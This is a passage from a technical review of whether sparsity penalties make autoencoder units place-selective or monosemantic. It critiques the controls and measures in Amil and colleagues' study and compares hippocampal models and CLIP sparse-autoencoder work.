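The size limits exclude some accidental place fields but not all. A unit that is active for a single image produces one blurred spot with about 91 bins above the 20% threshold, which is just too small to count as a place field. But if a unit is active for ten images from random places, on average about three of the 45 pairs of images would lie within nine bins of each other, close enough for their spots to merge into something that can count as a field. One or two place fields are therefore weaker evidence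 of spatial selectivity than they seem, unless one also knows how many fields appear when positions are shuffled among the images.

We should expect some real spatial selectivity, since neighbouring camera positions give similar views. But a map of the floor leaves out the camera's direction. In an arena that does not change, two position coordinates and one viewing angle determine each image. If 1,000 units divided these possibilities evenly, each might cover a tenth of the arena's width, a tenth of its depth and 36 degrees of direction. About 100 images come from a patch of floor that size, but only about ten of them face the right way. The unit would have a clear place field but be inactive for about 90% of the images taken inside it.

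Someone who named this unit after its place would predict its activity poorly. "The view of the cylinder from the near left" would be a better name. The unit also would not be disentangled, because its activity would depend on all three factors. Amil and colleagues do not report how their units depend on direction.

### Spatial information

Counting fields requires a threshold. Spatial information does not, and gives each unit a single score. Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues introduced it for neurons as a measure, in bits per spike, of how specific a cell's activity is to one place. If p(r) is the share of images from bin r, ν(r) the unit's average activity there and ν̄ its overall average, the score is

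SI = Σ p(r) · (ν(r)/ν̄) · log₂(ν(r)/ν̄),

where the sum runs over all bins. Bins without activity contribute zero. The table shows four units in an arena with four equally common bins.

| Unit | Average activity in each bin | Spatial information |
|---|---|---|
| Equally active everywhere | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 bits |
| Active in two bins | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 bit |
| Active in one bin | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 2 bits |
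| Same, plus a constant | 14, 10, 10, 10 | 0.02 bits |

The maximum score is the base-2 logarithm of the number of bins, so it is 2 bits for four bins. Amil and colleagues used 30 × 30 bins, for which the maximum would be 9.8 bits without blurring. The sparse autoencoders scored significantly higher than the dense ones.

The last two rows of the table show a problem with comparing the two kinds of network. Both units change by the same amount when the camera enters the first bin, and a decoder can subtract the constant, so they are equally useful for reconstruction, but one scores 2 bits and the other almost zero. As explained earlier, such constants don't increase a dense autoencoder's loss, while the orthonormal penalty discourages them.

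A constant added to a unit's activity also affects the count of place fields. The lowest activity of the unit in the last row is 71% of its highest, so every bin passes the 20% threshold and the marked area is too large to count as a field. Some dense units may therefore have a place preference that these measures miss. Subtracting each unit's lowest activity before scoring it would show how many do. Amil and colleagues do not describe such a correction.

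### The missing control for sparseness

Spatial information also tends to be higher for units that are rarely active, even if their activity is unrelated to position. Suppose a unit responds equally to only ten images, taken from random places. On a 30 × 30 grid with about 11 images per bin, these will usually fall in ten different bins. The unit's average activity in each of those bins is then 90 times its overall average, which gives a score of log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits. A unit that responds to a random half of all images would score about 0.06 bits.

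Blurring the maps lowers both values. If the blur has a standard deviation of three bins, the first unit would score roughly half a bit and the second less than 0.001 bits. The sparse unit still scores far higher, although neither unit has any relation to place.

Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022) measured this effect in real cells in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, using recordings from the hippocampus of nine mice running on tracks. Spatial information was above zero even after they shuffled the activity relative to the animals' positions, and it was highest for the least active cells. One cell with no significant place preference scored higher than a more active cell that had one. The place cells were active in an average of 27 time bins per session, more than the ten images per unit in the ideal code above.

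The usual remedy is to shuffle the data many times and compare the real score with the shuffled scores. For the autoencoders, this would mean randomly reassigning camera positions to images while leaving every activation unchanged. Each unit would then serve as its own control, with exactly the same sparseness. In *Gaze-informed, task-situated representation of space in primate hippocampus during virtual navigation*, the researchers subtracted the average score of 999 surrogate data sets from each cell's score. Sheintuch and colleagues found that subtracting the shuffled score can overcorrect when data are scarce, and developed a scaled version that needs less data to reach the true value.

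Amil and colleagues report no shuffled or sparseness-matched comparison for spatial information. Part of the difference they found must come from sparseness alone, but without such a comparison one can't tell how much.

Another control would test whether the penalty changes what units respond to or mainly raises the threshold at which they respond. One could set all but the strongest activations of each dense unit to zero, so that it is active for as few images as a typical sparse unit, and then draw its rate map. Nearby positions give similar views, so many dense units might then have place fields too, in which case the penalty mainly raises the threshold.

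### Position in the layer as a whole

Amil and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the camera's coordinates from a weighted sum of all 1,000 activations, and divided its error by the length of the arena's diagonal. By this measure, the dense autoencoders contained as much information about position as the sparse ones.

This is a larger version of the earlier example in which two units together represented a shape that neither represented alone. A linear decoder could recover the camera's position from either network, but in the dense network it would have to combine many units.

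The appendix describes a regression fitted to the activations, but the figure's caption refers to the rate maps, and the equality would be less convincing if the rate maps were used. They would make the task much easier, because blurring makes every map smooth, and a weighted sum of 1,000 different smooth maps can approximate a steady gradient from left to right even if the underlying activity was random. The study estimated chance from 1,000 random permutations of the maps' values, which destroy the smoothness as well as the relation to place. Maps made from shuffled images and blurred in the same way would be a stricter baseline.

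### Receptive fields in image space

If a unit responds to a place only because of what the camera sees there, its preferred images should resemble one another. Amil and colleagues tested this in five steps:

1. They passed every image through CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, which turned each image into 512 numbers.
2. They reduced these to two with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together, so that each image became a point on a plane.
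3. For each unit, they selected the images that activated it above a set share of its maximum, such as 50%.
4. They looked for clusters among the selected points with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points in dense regions. A region counted as dense if there were at least four points within a radius of 1.
5. They drew the convex hull around each cluster, which is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around the points.

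Each hull is a receptive field in image space. Overlap was measured as the area two hulls share divided by the area they cover together, averaged over all pairs. For example, two equal squares, one shifted sideways by half its width, have an overlap of one third.

The hulls in the sparse autoencoders together covered the whole image space with little overlap, while those in the dense autoencoders tended to overlap significantly more. Amil and colleagues repeated the measurement with a range of activation thresholds.

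Low overlap partly reflects the small size of the hulls. Two randomly placed patches that each cover 1% of the plane share on average about 0.5% of their combined area, while two that each cover half of it share about 33%. Constant activity also inflates the overlap between dense units, since a unit that never falls below half its maximum has a hull that spans all the images. A comparison with randomly placed hulls of the same sizes would show whether the hulls of sparse units overlap less than their selectivity alone implies.

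Amil and colleagues chose the clustering radius and the minimum number of points by extensive visual inspection, and write that both depend heavily on the data set. A larger radius would merge separate clusters into one hull, including the empty space between them. A smaller radius would break clusters up, and units with fewer than four neighbouring images would drop out of the average. The paper reports no results with other settings, so it is hard to tell how much the size of the difference depends on them.

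Projecting to two dimensions adds further uncertainty because UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances or areas. A hull twice as large need not contain views that are twice as varied. Views that differ in position and direction vary in at least three dimensions, so flattening them can place unlike images side by side or separate similar ones. The similarity between images also depends on CLIP's embeddings, which reflect its training on captions.

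These choices seem unlikely to have created the whole difference, because the training penalty directly discourages units from being active for the same images. Counting the images that strongly activate both units of a pair would be simpler and wouldn't require CLIP, UMAP or DBSCAN, but it would mostly confirm that the penalty worked. The hulls add evidence that images that activate the same unit look alike, because two units that were never active together could still have overlapping hulls if their preferred images were interleaved.

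### Decoding the activity of one unit

Amil and colleagues also used a clamping test to see what a single unit contributes to the output. They set one unit to the highest activation it had reached on any image, set the other 999 to zero and ran the decoder. For the sparse autoencoders, the resulting pictures strongly resembled the training images, with recognisable scenes from the arenas.

The test complements the activity maps because it concerns the decoder rather than the encoder. If the picture a unit produces shows the same view as the images that activate it, a person has two independent reasons to name the unit after that view. The evidence here is a set of example units judged by eye. Amil and colleagues do not report what share of the 1,000 units produced a recognisable scene, or whether people could match the pictures to the images that activated each unit.

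They do not describe a dense comparison either, and a fair one would be hard to make. Having one unit active and all others at zero is close to a state that occurs on real images in a sparse autoencoder, but it may never occur in a dense one. A meaningless picture from a dense unit might therefore only show that the decoder cannot handle such an unusual input. Changing one unit slightly while leaving the others at their values for a real image would be fairer to both.

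### What the population measures add

Amil and colleagues also made two measurements of the whole layer. For the first, they applied principal component analysis to the activations and ranked the components by how much variance each explains. If the variance falls with rank n as n^(−α), then α = 1 means the 100th component has a tenth of the variance of the 10th, and α = 0 means they have the same variance. They fitted α over components 10 to 100. It was close to 1 for the dense autoencoders, about the value other researchers have found in mouse visual cortex. It was much lower for the sparse autoencoders, where variance hardly fell with rank.

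Amil and colleagues take the flat spectrum as a sign that the sparse code captures fine details of the images. But the penalty pushes the co-activation matrix ZᵀZ towards the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all equal. A code that assigned images at random to clusters of equal size would also have a flat spectrum. The result confirms that training spread activity evenly across many directions, but not that those directions mean anything.

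In the dense autoencoders, similar images had similar codes. The sparsity penalty disrupted this relation. Two nearly identical views may activate different units if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary between clusters.

The second measurement found that decoder vectors overlap in the sparse autoencoders but not in the dense ones. Amil and colleagues read this as a sign of mixed selectivity, a term from neuroscience for neurons that respond to combinations of variables. A simpler explanation is that if each unit has to reproduce most of a view by itself, many decoder vectors must include the floor and sky that appear in most views. Suppose one unit draws sky and a wall, another draws sky and a cylinder, and the vectors for sky, wall and cylinder are perpendicular and equal in length. The two units' decoder vectors then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even if no image activates both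 units.

The two readings are compatible, since a unit for "wall under sky" responds to a combination. But we can't tell from overlapping output weights which variables affect a unit's activity. That would require changing the position, the direction and the objects one at a time.

### A stored view or a reusable feature

A unit that responds to a cluster of similar views is selective, and a person may be able to name it, but it is less clear that it is a feature in the sense interpretability researchers usually intend. A reusable feature is a part or property, such as a red door, that recurs in otherwise different images and combines with other features. A stored view is a whole scene, or a group of nearly identical scenes, that a unit responds to as a single thing.

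A unit that represents a feature should respond differently from one that stores a whole view when part of the image changes. Suppose an arena contains a red door and a blue box. A unit for the door should stay active when someone removes the box or moves the camera so that the door appears against another wall. A unit for the stored view of both would become much less active. Clamping two units at once could also separate the two cases. Two feature units should produce a scene with both features, whereas two stored-view units should produce something like a double exposure. Amil and colleagues clamped units one at a time and did not edit the images.

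Most of the evidence from Amil and colleagues suggests that the units store views. Single units produce whole scenes, the decoder vectors share content, and similar images can have unrelated codes. They describe the process as forming discrete memories of visual events. But the units are generally not memories of single images, since there are ten times as many images as units.

A model of the hippocampus suggests why a sparse code might suit memory better than concepts. In *Distinguishing examples while building concepts in hippocampal and artificial networks*, Kang and Toyoizumi simulated a memory network that stores each experience in two forms, one dense and correlated with other experiences, the other sparse and decorrelated. As the network stored more experiences, the dense versions merged along the features they shared, while the sparse versions remained distinct. The network is not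 an autoencoder, so the result does not apply directly to autoencoders, but it weakens the assumption that a sparser code is always closer to a set of concepts.

The units' performance in new arenas is the best evidence that they don't just reflect memorized training images. Amil and colleagues trained each sparse autoencoder in one arena and measured its units in the other three without further training. The units had about as many place fields as in the training arena, and neither spatial information nor position decoding error became significantly worse.

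So the encoder had learned to divide up images in a way that also works on new ones. Amil and colleagues compare this with locality-sensitive hashing, a fast search technique that assigns similar items to the same bucket. Such a hash function can sort new items without identifying them, and its buckets need not correspond to anything a person would name. To show that a single unit is a reusable feature, a study would have to find that it responds to the same thing in both arenas, such as a wall on the left. This study compares averages over all units, which would look the same even if every unit responded to something unrelated in the new arena. An untrained encoder with equally sparse activity would also be a useful control, since it might divide up new views almost as well.

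Besides memories or features, sparse units could be tiles that each cover part of a continuous quantity. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement, in which each unit responds to a limited range of values. A small, fixed group of units can instead represent the whole range together through the strength of their activity. The paper's evidence comes from language models and synthetic data, but the distinction fits the arenas well. The camera's position and direction are continuous, and units that each cover a small range of both would be tiles. Such a unit has a definite meaning, like one square on a map, but identifying the quantity it belongs to requires looking at its neighbours too.

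### The same penalty on sound

Tiling is easier to see in a simpler experiment from the same study. Amil and colleagues generated a tone that rose steadily from 10 to 80 Hz over 100 seconds and cut it into 99,001 overlapping one-second slices. They trained sparse and dense autoencoders with 100 latent units on the slices and set λ to 10,000 for the sparse ones. Each batch had 256 slices, more than the number of latent units, so the penalty could in principle reach zero, unlike in the image experiment.

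Each unit in the sparse autoencoders came to respond to a narrow band of frequencies, and together the bands covered the whole range evenly. The dense autoencoders developed no such bands. Clamping a sparse unit produced a sound wave of a particular frequency. When most of the training slices came from around 45 Hz, the bands near that frequency became narrower and more crowded.

The last result fits the idea that the penalty acts as a form of clustering, because units with equal total activity have to divide common inputs more finely than rare inputs. It also means that what a unit represents depends on how often the experimenter sampled each input. Amil and colleagues suggest that the same effect could explain why animals have more place fields near rewards, because animals spend more time there.

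Frequency is a known factor with a simple name, so there is better evidence that a person can describe these units than there is for the image units. But each slice also has a phase, the point in the cycle where its wave begins. The network must encode phase to reproduce the slice accurately, and the published tuning curves show only frequency. A unit might respond to 45 Hz only when the wave starts near its peak, much as a unit with a place field might respond only when the camera faces one way.

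### Whether an agent can use the code

Finally, Amil and colleagues tested whether the codes help an artificial agent act. They gave the 1,000 activations, instead of pixels, to a deep Q-network, which learns to predict the future reward for each available action. The agents had to find rewards in the four arenas, for example by entering the cylinder or by pushing an obstacle out of the way to leave the box. Each agent played 5,000 episodes, and they ran each combination of task and code 20 to 27 times.

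The sparse code did better than the dense code in Cylinder, seemed to do worse in Object Permanence and Thorndike, and did equally well in the Double T-maze. Amil and colleagues conclude only that sparse codes can be suitable for such tasks, and they call for tests with more tasks and models. Even a clear advantage for the sparse code would be weak evidence about single units, because the Q-network's first layer combines all 1,000 activations and can use information spread over many of them.

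## Whether other autoencoder models develop place-selective units

Amil and colleagues found more place-selective units with an activity penalty than without one, but they tested only one penalty on one kind of network. Several other groups have modelled the hippocampus as an autoencoder. Most used simulated sensory signals instead of images, and few trained the same network with and without a penalty, so their results are only indirect evidence of whether sparseness makes units place-selective.

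### Compressing memories

Benna and Fusi's *Place cells may simply be memory cells* (2021) explains place cells through memory rather than navigation. Many experiences are similar, so a network can save capacity by storing what they share once and then storing only how each one differs. These differences are sparse, and memory networks can hold more sparse patterns than dense ones. Experiences in the same place resemble one another, so compressing them should produce units whose activity depends on place.

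A simulated animal crosses a square arena in straight lines from wall to wall. Three variables describe its situation: its direction, its distance from the last wall, and the point where it left that wall. A fixed random network mixes these variables nonlinearly, and an autoencoder with sigmoid units and a sparsity penalty learns to reconstruct the mixture. Among 36 randomly chosen units, some have one place field, some have several, and others are active along a wall.

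The control was a random encoder, whose weights stay at their random starting values. Benna and Fusi set its threshold to make it as sparse as the trained network. Its maps were noisier and looked less like place fields. This sparseness-matched comparison, which Amil and colleagues lacked, suggests that sparse activity alone does not produce clear fields from mixed inputs. Benna and Fusi write that mixed inputs require both learned weights and a sparsity penalty, but the comparison tests only the need for learning, because both networks were sparse and neither was trained without a penalty.

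### Place fields without a penalty

A dense autoencoder can have place-selective units, as an earlier model from Amil's group did. In *Entorhinal mismatch*, Santos-Pata, Amil and colleagues (2021) trained the model on reconstruction error alone, with no activity penalty. It had three hidden layers of 100, 80 and 100 ReLU units, and units in all three layers developed place fields.

The input probably explains much of this, because it was already tuned to places. For each position, the network received the activity of 90 simulated grid cells, which are active at regularly spaced points, and 210 sensory cells, each active in a random third of the arena's 36 squares. Benna and Fusi note that when inputs have smooth, localised fields, random connections and sparse activity are enough to produce place-like units. Santos-Pata and colleagues do not describe an untrained version of the network, which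 would have shown how much the training contributed.

The two studies may also disagree about dense autoencoders partly because they counted fields differently. The earlier study subtracted each unit's lowest activity before applying a threshold, a correction that Amil and colleagues do not describe in their later one.

### A penalty on average activity

Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues (2024), in *Time Makes Space*, trained a recurrent autoencoder, in which the 1,000 hidden units also receive one another's earlier activity. An artificial agent wandered through a simulated room. Its input was a set of sensory signals, each varying smoothly and randomly across the floor. The network received a noisy version with up to 20% of the signals hidden and had to reconstruct the complete one. The loss added the penalty

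(λ/N) Σₙ r̄ₙ²,

where r̄ₙ is the average activity of unit n, N is the number of units and λ was 200.

This penalty favours spreading activity over many units, since the total penalty for two units that each average 0.1 is half that for one unit that averages 0.2. Like the KL penalty, it depends only on each unit's average activity, so it does not directly favour selective units. However, it discourages the large biases that let a dense autoencoder avoid the effect of its ReLU. A network with this penalty is a sparse autoencoder in the sense used here, although Wang and colleagues write that their model needs no explicit sparsity constraint.

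About 10% of the units were active above a low threshold. Of these, about 80% had a spatial information score above 5 bits, compared with an average of 0.29 bits for the input signals. A unit scores 5 bits if it is equally active throughout one spot covering 1/32 of the room and silent elsewhere. In the 1 × 1 m room, that spot would be a circle about 20 cm across. The supplement describes bins of 30 × 30 cm, which would cap the score at about 4 bits, so the actual bins were probably finer. Chance probably contributed little to the high scores. It can inflate the scores of rarely active units when data are scarce, but these maps averaged 20 recordings of 20 minutes each, or 480,000 time steps in total.

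When Wang and colleagues raised λ, the strength of the penalty, all the active units became place-selective. This is good evidence that the penalty's strength matters, although they do not state whether the range of λ they tested included zero. Place fields also required more than 100 sensory signals.

### Whether the order of experience matters

Wang and colleagues attribute the place fields to the gradual change in an animal's experience over time as it moves. But Amil and colleagues found place fields after presenting their images in random order.

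Wang and colleagues' explanation for a single unit's place field does not depend on the order in which an animal visits places. Suppose the animal runs on a circular track and receives two signals, the cosine and the sine of its angle θ. A ReLU unit with weights (1, 0) and a bias of −0.9 has the activation max(0, cos θ − 0.9). It is active only within about 26 degrees of θ = 0, so it has one place field. With a bias of 1, it would be active almost everywhere. The field exists because neighbouring places give similar inputs and the bias is negative enough. Shuffled images still meet the first condition, since nearby camera positions give similar views.

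The order of inputs can matter in a recurrent network. Each unit in this network keeps 90% of its previous state at each 50-millisecond step, so its activity blends inputs from roughly the last half second. At the agent's typical speed of 5 cm per second, those inputs come from places within about 2.5 cm of each other. If the agent jumped around at random, the unit would blend inputs from unrelated places. Training on the same smooth signals in random order would separate the effect of time from that of similarity between places, but Wang and colleagues describe no such test.

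Temporal order also matters when it supplies the training signal. The model in *Predictive sequence learning in the hippocampal formation* (2024) learns to predict its next input, and the one in *Representations in the hippocampal-entorhinal system emerge from learning sensory predictions* learns to give similar codes to successive visual observations. Both develop place-like units, though an autoencoder can also develop them without using temporal order.

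### Models that fail to learn place fields

Lane, Simos and Priestley (2024), in *Network mechanisms for statistical learning and place field formation in the hippocampus*, report that models of this kind often fail to learn place fields in simple navigation simulations. The models that failed include some whose place fields other researchers had attributed to limits on activity. Their own autoencoder favours codes with high dimensionality, meaning that activity varies in many independent directions, and it learned localised fields reliably across tasks. The source is a short conference abstract that gives no numbers and does not name the models that failed, so it is a reason for caution rather than a measure of how often such models fail.

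A calculation suggests why dimensionality might succeed where a plain limit on activity fails. The abstract gives no formula, but a common measure is the participation ratio. Computed without subtracting the units' means, it is

D = T² / tr((ZᵀZ)²), with T = tr(ZᵀZ),

where Z holds the activations and T is their total squared activity. Codes P and Q from the first section, with one unit active for every image and all units active for one image, both have D = 1. Code R, with a different unit for each image, has D = 4. L1 is the same for all three.

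The squared norm in the orthonormal penalty equals n − 2T + T²/D for n units, so for a given total activity T, lowering the penalty is the same as raising D. If Lane and colleagues used a similar measure, their positive result and that of Amil and colleagues may have the same cause.

Like the orthonormal penalty, D stays the same when the code is rotated. Lane and colleagues link their sparse solutions to nonnegative units, which fits the theorems on nonnegative codes. *Learning Place Cell Representations and Context-Dependent Remapping* (Pettersen, Rogge and Lepperød, 2024) gives a clearer case, though its network is not an autoencoder and receives positions rather than images. Training makes the network's activity patterns similar for nearby positions and dissimilar for distant ones, and also penalises squared activity. Rotating the whole code does not change the loss, yet most units developed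 place fields. The model requires units to be nonnegative, and no other constraint in it treats the unit axes differently from other directions.

### How sensitive the units are to the strength of sparsity

Testolin, De Filippo De Grazia and Zorzi (2017), in *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models*, varied sparsity more systematically, but in a task about visual space rather than places in a room. The input was a simulated retina of 17 × 17 neurons with one spot of activity, plus signals for the positions of the eye and of an effector such as the hand. They trained autoencoders and restricted Boltzmann machines with 400 hidden units and target average activities from 0.004 (very sparse) to 0.3, using ten networks for each setting.

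They then checked whether each unit's response to the spot also depended on the position of the eye or the hand. In the Boltzmann machines, about 10% of units depended on neither and 40 to 50% on both, with little change as sparsity varied. The autoencoders were extremely sensitive to sparsity. Under a strong sparsity constraint, about 60% of their units depended on both. As the constraint weakened, this dependence gradually disappeared, until most units responded only to the position of the spot.

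More sparsity therefore produced more units that combine several factors, which agrees with the earlier calculation that sparsity penalties can favour such units. But part of the trend may come from the measure. It compares a unit's highest and lowest activations, so constant activity, which is more likely under weak sparsity, can hide a dependence on the eye or the hand.

Testolin and colleagues also trained autoencoders without a sparsity constraint, but these failed their test of learning, which required a linear readout to locate the target of a movement to within 3 degrees. Autoencoders with a sparsity target of 0.004 failed too, while a sparsity target of 0.05 gave the lowest error, about 0.9 degrees. The weakest constraint that passed, a sparsity target of 0.8, left the code almost completely dense, with S at about 0.03 per unit and 0.02 per input. Boltzmann machines were much sparser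 even without a constraint, with S at about 0.44 per unit and 0.72 per input.

The best level of sparsity also depends on the data. In *Optimal sparsity in autoencoder memory models of the hippocampus* (2025), Shah, Hen and colleagues trained autoencoders with 600 sigmoid units on artificial patterns and penalised the difference between the average activity for each pattern and a target. To test memory, they flipped about 20% of a pattern's elements and checked whether a decoder could recover the original from the hidden layer. The best target was 0.075 when the patterns had little in common and 0.05 when many were variants of the same few.

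A weak penalty usually gave better memory than a strong one, and it let the networks settle at codes much denser than the target. Penalty strength is therefore a poor guide to a network's sparsity, which has to be measured from its activity. Shah and colleagues describe no network without a penalty and did not examine what single units respond to. Their inputs contain no positions or images, so the best sparsity for memory need not be the best for place fields. *Hippocampal place field formation by sparse, local learning of visual features* (Ulrich, Posani and colleagues, 2024) connects memory and place fields, and reports from simulations that the smoothness and compressibility of the input change how place fields cover an environment.

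### Fields that move during training

A place field can also move if training continues. Benna and Fusi compared the maps of the same units after different training sessions. Even when the animal's paths had the same statistics, the average overlap between maps was below 0.7, and it was lower when the animal favoured a different corner. The layer as a whole was more stable than its single units, since a linear decoder fitted in one session could still find the animal's position in another with an error well below chance.

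Wang and colleagues moved their agent repeatedly through 20 rooms. The whole layer's activity correlated at 0.71 between the second and third visits to the same room, compared with 0.16 between different rooms. After the third visit, the correlation between successive visits rose above 0.8, though fields still drifted slowly. Each study followed units within a single network, so neither shows whether a new network would develop the same fields.

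### Where place-selective units have and have not appeared

| Model | Input | Constraint on activity | Same network without it | Place-selective units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amil and colleagues | Images | Orthonormal penalty | Yes | Most units with the penalty; many without it had no definite field |
| Benna and Fusi | Mixed signals for position and direction | Sparsity penalty | No, a random encoder | Some units; noisier maps in the random encoder |
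| Santos-Pata and colleagues | Simulated grid and sensory cells | None | Not applicable | In all three hidden layers |
| Wang and colleagues | Smooth simulated signals | Penalty on squared average activity | Not stated | About 80% of active units |
| Lane and colleagues | Navigation simulations | High dimensionality favoured | Not stated | Reliably; often absent in other models |

Place-selective units have appeared when neighbouring places give similar inputs and unit activity cannot be negative. If the inputs are already tuned to places, no activity penalty is needed. With less localised inputs, the successful autoencoders all had some constraint on activity, but Lane and colleagues' report suggests that limiting activity is not always enough. Place fields also failed to appear when Wang and colleagues supplied too few sensory signals, and were unclear when Benna and Fusi left the weights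 random. Of the five models in the table, only Amil and colleagues' model learned from images, and only they compared place fields in the same network with and without a penalty. For image-trained autoencoders, the claim that the penalty itself produces place-selective units therefore depends on their study alone.

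## Sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of image models

Researchers have tested single units far more often in autoencoders trained on activations, which only have to separate concepts that an image model has already learned. Most studies compare the autoencoder's units with the image model's own neurons as the dense baseline, rather than with a second autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty.

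### More features than neurons

Many of those neurons are polysemantic. In InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, as Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that if there are more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron, so some neurons have to respond to more than one.

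In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on artificial data, including five features that had to fit into two dimensions. They found that networks can store more features than they have dimensions if the features are sparse, but the features then interfere with each other somewhat.

Suppose the five features point in evenly spaced directions, 72 degrees apart, and an autoencoder has one ReLU unit for each direction. If one feature is present at strength 1, its own unit receives 1, the two neighbouring units receive 0.31 each, and the other two receive −0.81. A bias of −0.31 therefore silences every unit except the correct one. But if two features that are not neighbours are present together, their own units receive only 0.19 each, while the unit between them receives 0.62. The bias then silences both correct units and leaves the wrong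 one active. So features can share neurons only if few are present at once, and separating them takes more units than the input has dimensions.

One could instead make the original model sparse. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues did this with language models, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example in which a network has a single on/off neuron and must predict a different word for each of four equally common features, exactly one of which is present each time. The average cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting categories, is 0.82 if the neuron is on for one feature and 0.69 if it is on for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

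Repeating the calculation with squared error, which autoencoders use, gives 0.5 in both cases, so reconstruction error favours neither the polysemantic unit nor the monosemantic one in this example.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) was an early test of sparse autoencoders on an image model. Other researchers had already found neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves in particular orientations, but some orientations in between had no such neuron. Gorton trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on five early layers and found units for several of the missing orientations. To determine what each unit responded to, Gorton used artificial images of curves with different orientations and radii.

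Another neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three units, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton then trained two more autoencoders with stronger L1 penalties. As the penalty increased, the highest activation of the double-curve unit fell and the highest activations of the single-curve units rose.

This is direct evidence that a stronger L1 penalty can separate two meanings, although it comes from one neuron and three autoencoders. It also fits the earlier analysis of combination units, which reduce total activity only when both factors are present, since two differently oriented curves probably seldom appear at the same spot. Gorton expected such results to be typical but presented them as examples, not as a systematic test.

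### The Monosemanticity Score

To compare whole layers, one needs a number for each unit. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another. A separate image model, the scoring encoder, turns every image into a vector. The similarity sᵢⱼ of two images is the cosine similarity of their vectors. After rescaling the unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, the score is

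MS = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ,

where aᵢ is the rescaled activation for image i and both sums run over all pairs of different images.

For example, take two pictures of parrots, one of a phone and one of a ruler. The parrot pictures have a similarity of 0.8, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1.

| Unit | Parrot 1 | Parrot 2 | Phone | Ruler | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
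| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |

For unit C, the three pairs with nonzero weight give (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1) / 1.25 = 0.38.

Pach and colleagues describe the score in words as a weighted average, but their printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. With that formula, unit A would score only 0.11, and any unit that is active for few images would score close to zero. They report scores of up to 1, so they must have used the weighted average.

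### Width and sparsity in CLIP

Pach and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of CLIP's image encoder for ImageNet pictures. To compute the scores, they used DINOv2, an image model trained without captions or labels. The table gives results for autoencoders trained on CLIP's last layer with the BatchTopK rule and about 20 active units per image.

| | Units | Mean score | Best score |
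|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own neurons | 768 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, same width | 768 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| 4 times as wide | 3,072 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 16 times as wide | 12,288 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| 64 times as wide | 49,152 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The scores rise even when the autoencoder is no wider than the layer, so extra units can't fully explain the increase. Extra width raises the mean score only up to a point.

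The best score keeps rising as the autoencoders get wider, but a larger set of units is also more likely to contain an extreme one. If only two test images activate a unit, its score is the similarity of that one pair, which can be nearly 1 if the images are near-duplicates. The widest autoencoders also have the lowest scores, about −0.1, as one would expect if some scores depend on very few images.

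They varied sparsity using Matryoshka autoencoders, in which smaller groups of units must also reconstruct the input without the rest. K is the average number of active units per image during training.

| K | Mean score | Variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 74.9% |

The paper says the autoencoder in this table is 16 times as wide as the layer, but the figures for K = 20 match its other results for an autoencoder of the same width as the layer. In either case, only K changes within the table. With fewer active units, the scores are higher, but the autoencoder reconstructs CLIP's activations less accurately.

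In a check with 71 people and 1,000 pairs of units, the majority usually agreed with the score about which unit's images looked more alike. They agreed about 56% of the time when the two units' scores were almost equal and more than 90% of the time when the scores were far apart.

### Why CLIP's own neurons score so low

CLIP's neurons would score near zero even if many of them had a clear preference. Unlike the units of a sparse autoencoder, most of these neurons are well above their minimum value for almost every image, so almost every image counts towards the score. The neurons' scores are all very close to 0.0135, which is presumably about the average similarity of two random test images.

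Suppose a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 for 100 parrot pictures and about 0.5 for 9,900 other images. If each pair of parrot pictures has a similarity of 0.8 and every other pair has a similarity of 0.0135, the neuron scores 0.0138. A unit with an activation of 1 for the parrot pictures and 0 for the other images scores 0.8. Anyone who looked only at the images that activate each one most strongly would call both parrot detectors.

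A fairer test would keep each neuron's strongest activations and set the rest to zero before scoring it. Pach and colleagues do not report this control, so it is unclear from their scores how much of the gain comes from finding better directions and how much from removing weak responses. Amil and colleagues' comparison of place fields also lacked this control.

They also lack a dense autoencoder trained on the same activations. CLIP's neurons are only one of many codes such an autoencoder could learn. The comparison between values of K avoids both problems because every network in it is sparse.

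### Two penalties for Top-k

Changing k also changes how well the autoencoder can reconstruct its input. In *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini kept k fixed and added a penalty to the Top-k rule, which researchers had adopted largely to avoid the side effects of the L1 penalty. Both penalties they tried act on the activations before Top-k selects the k largest.

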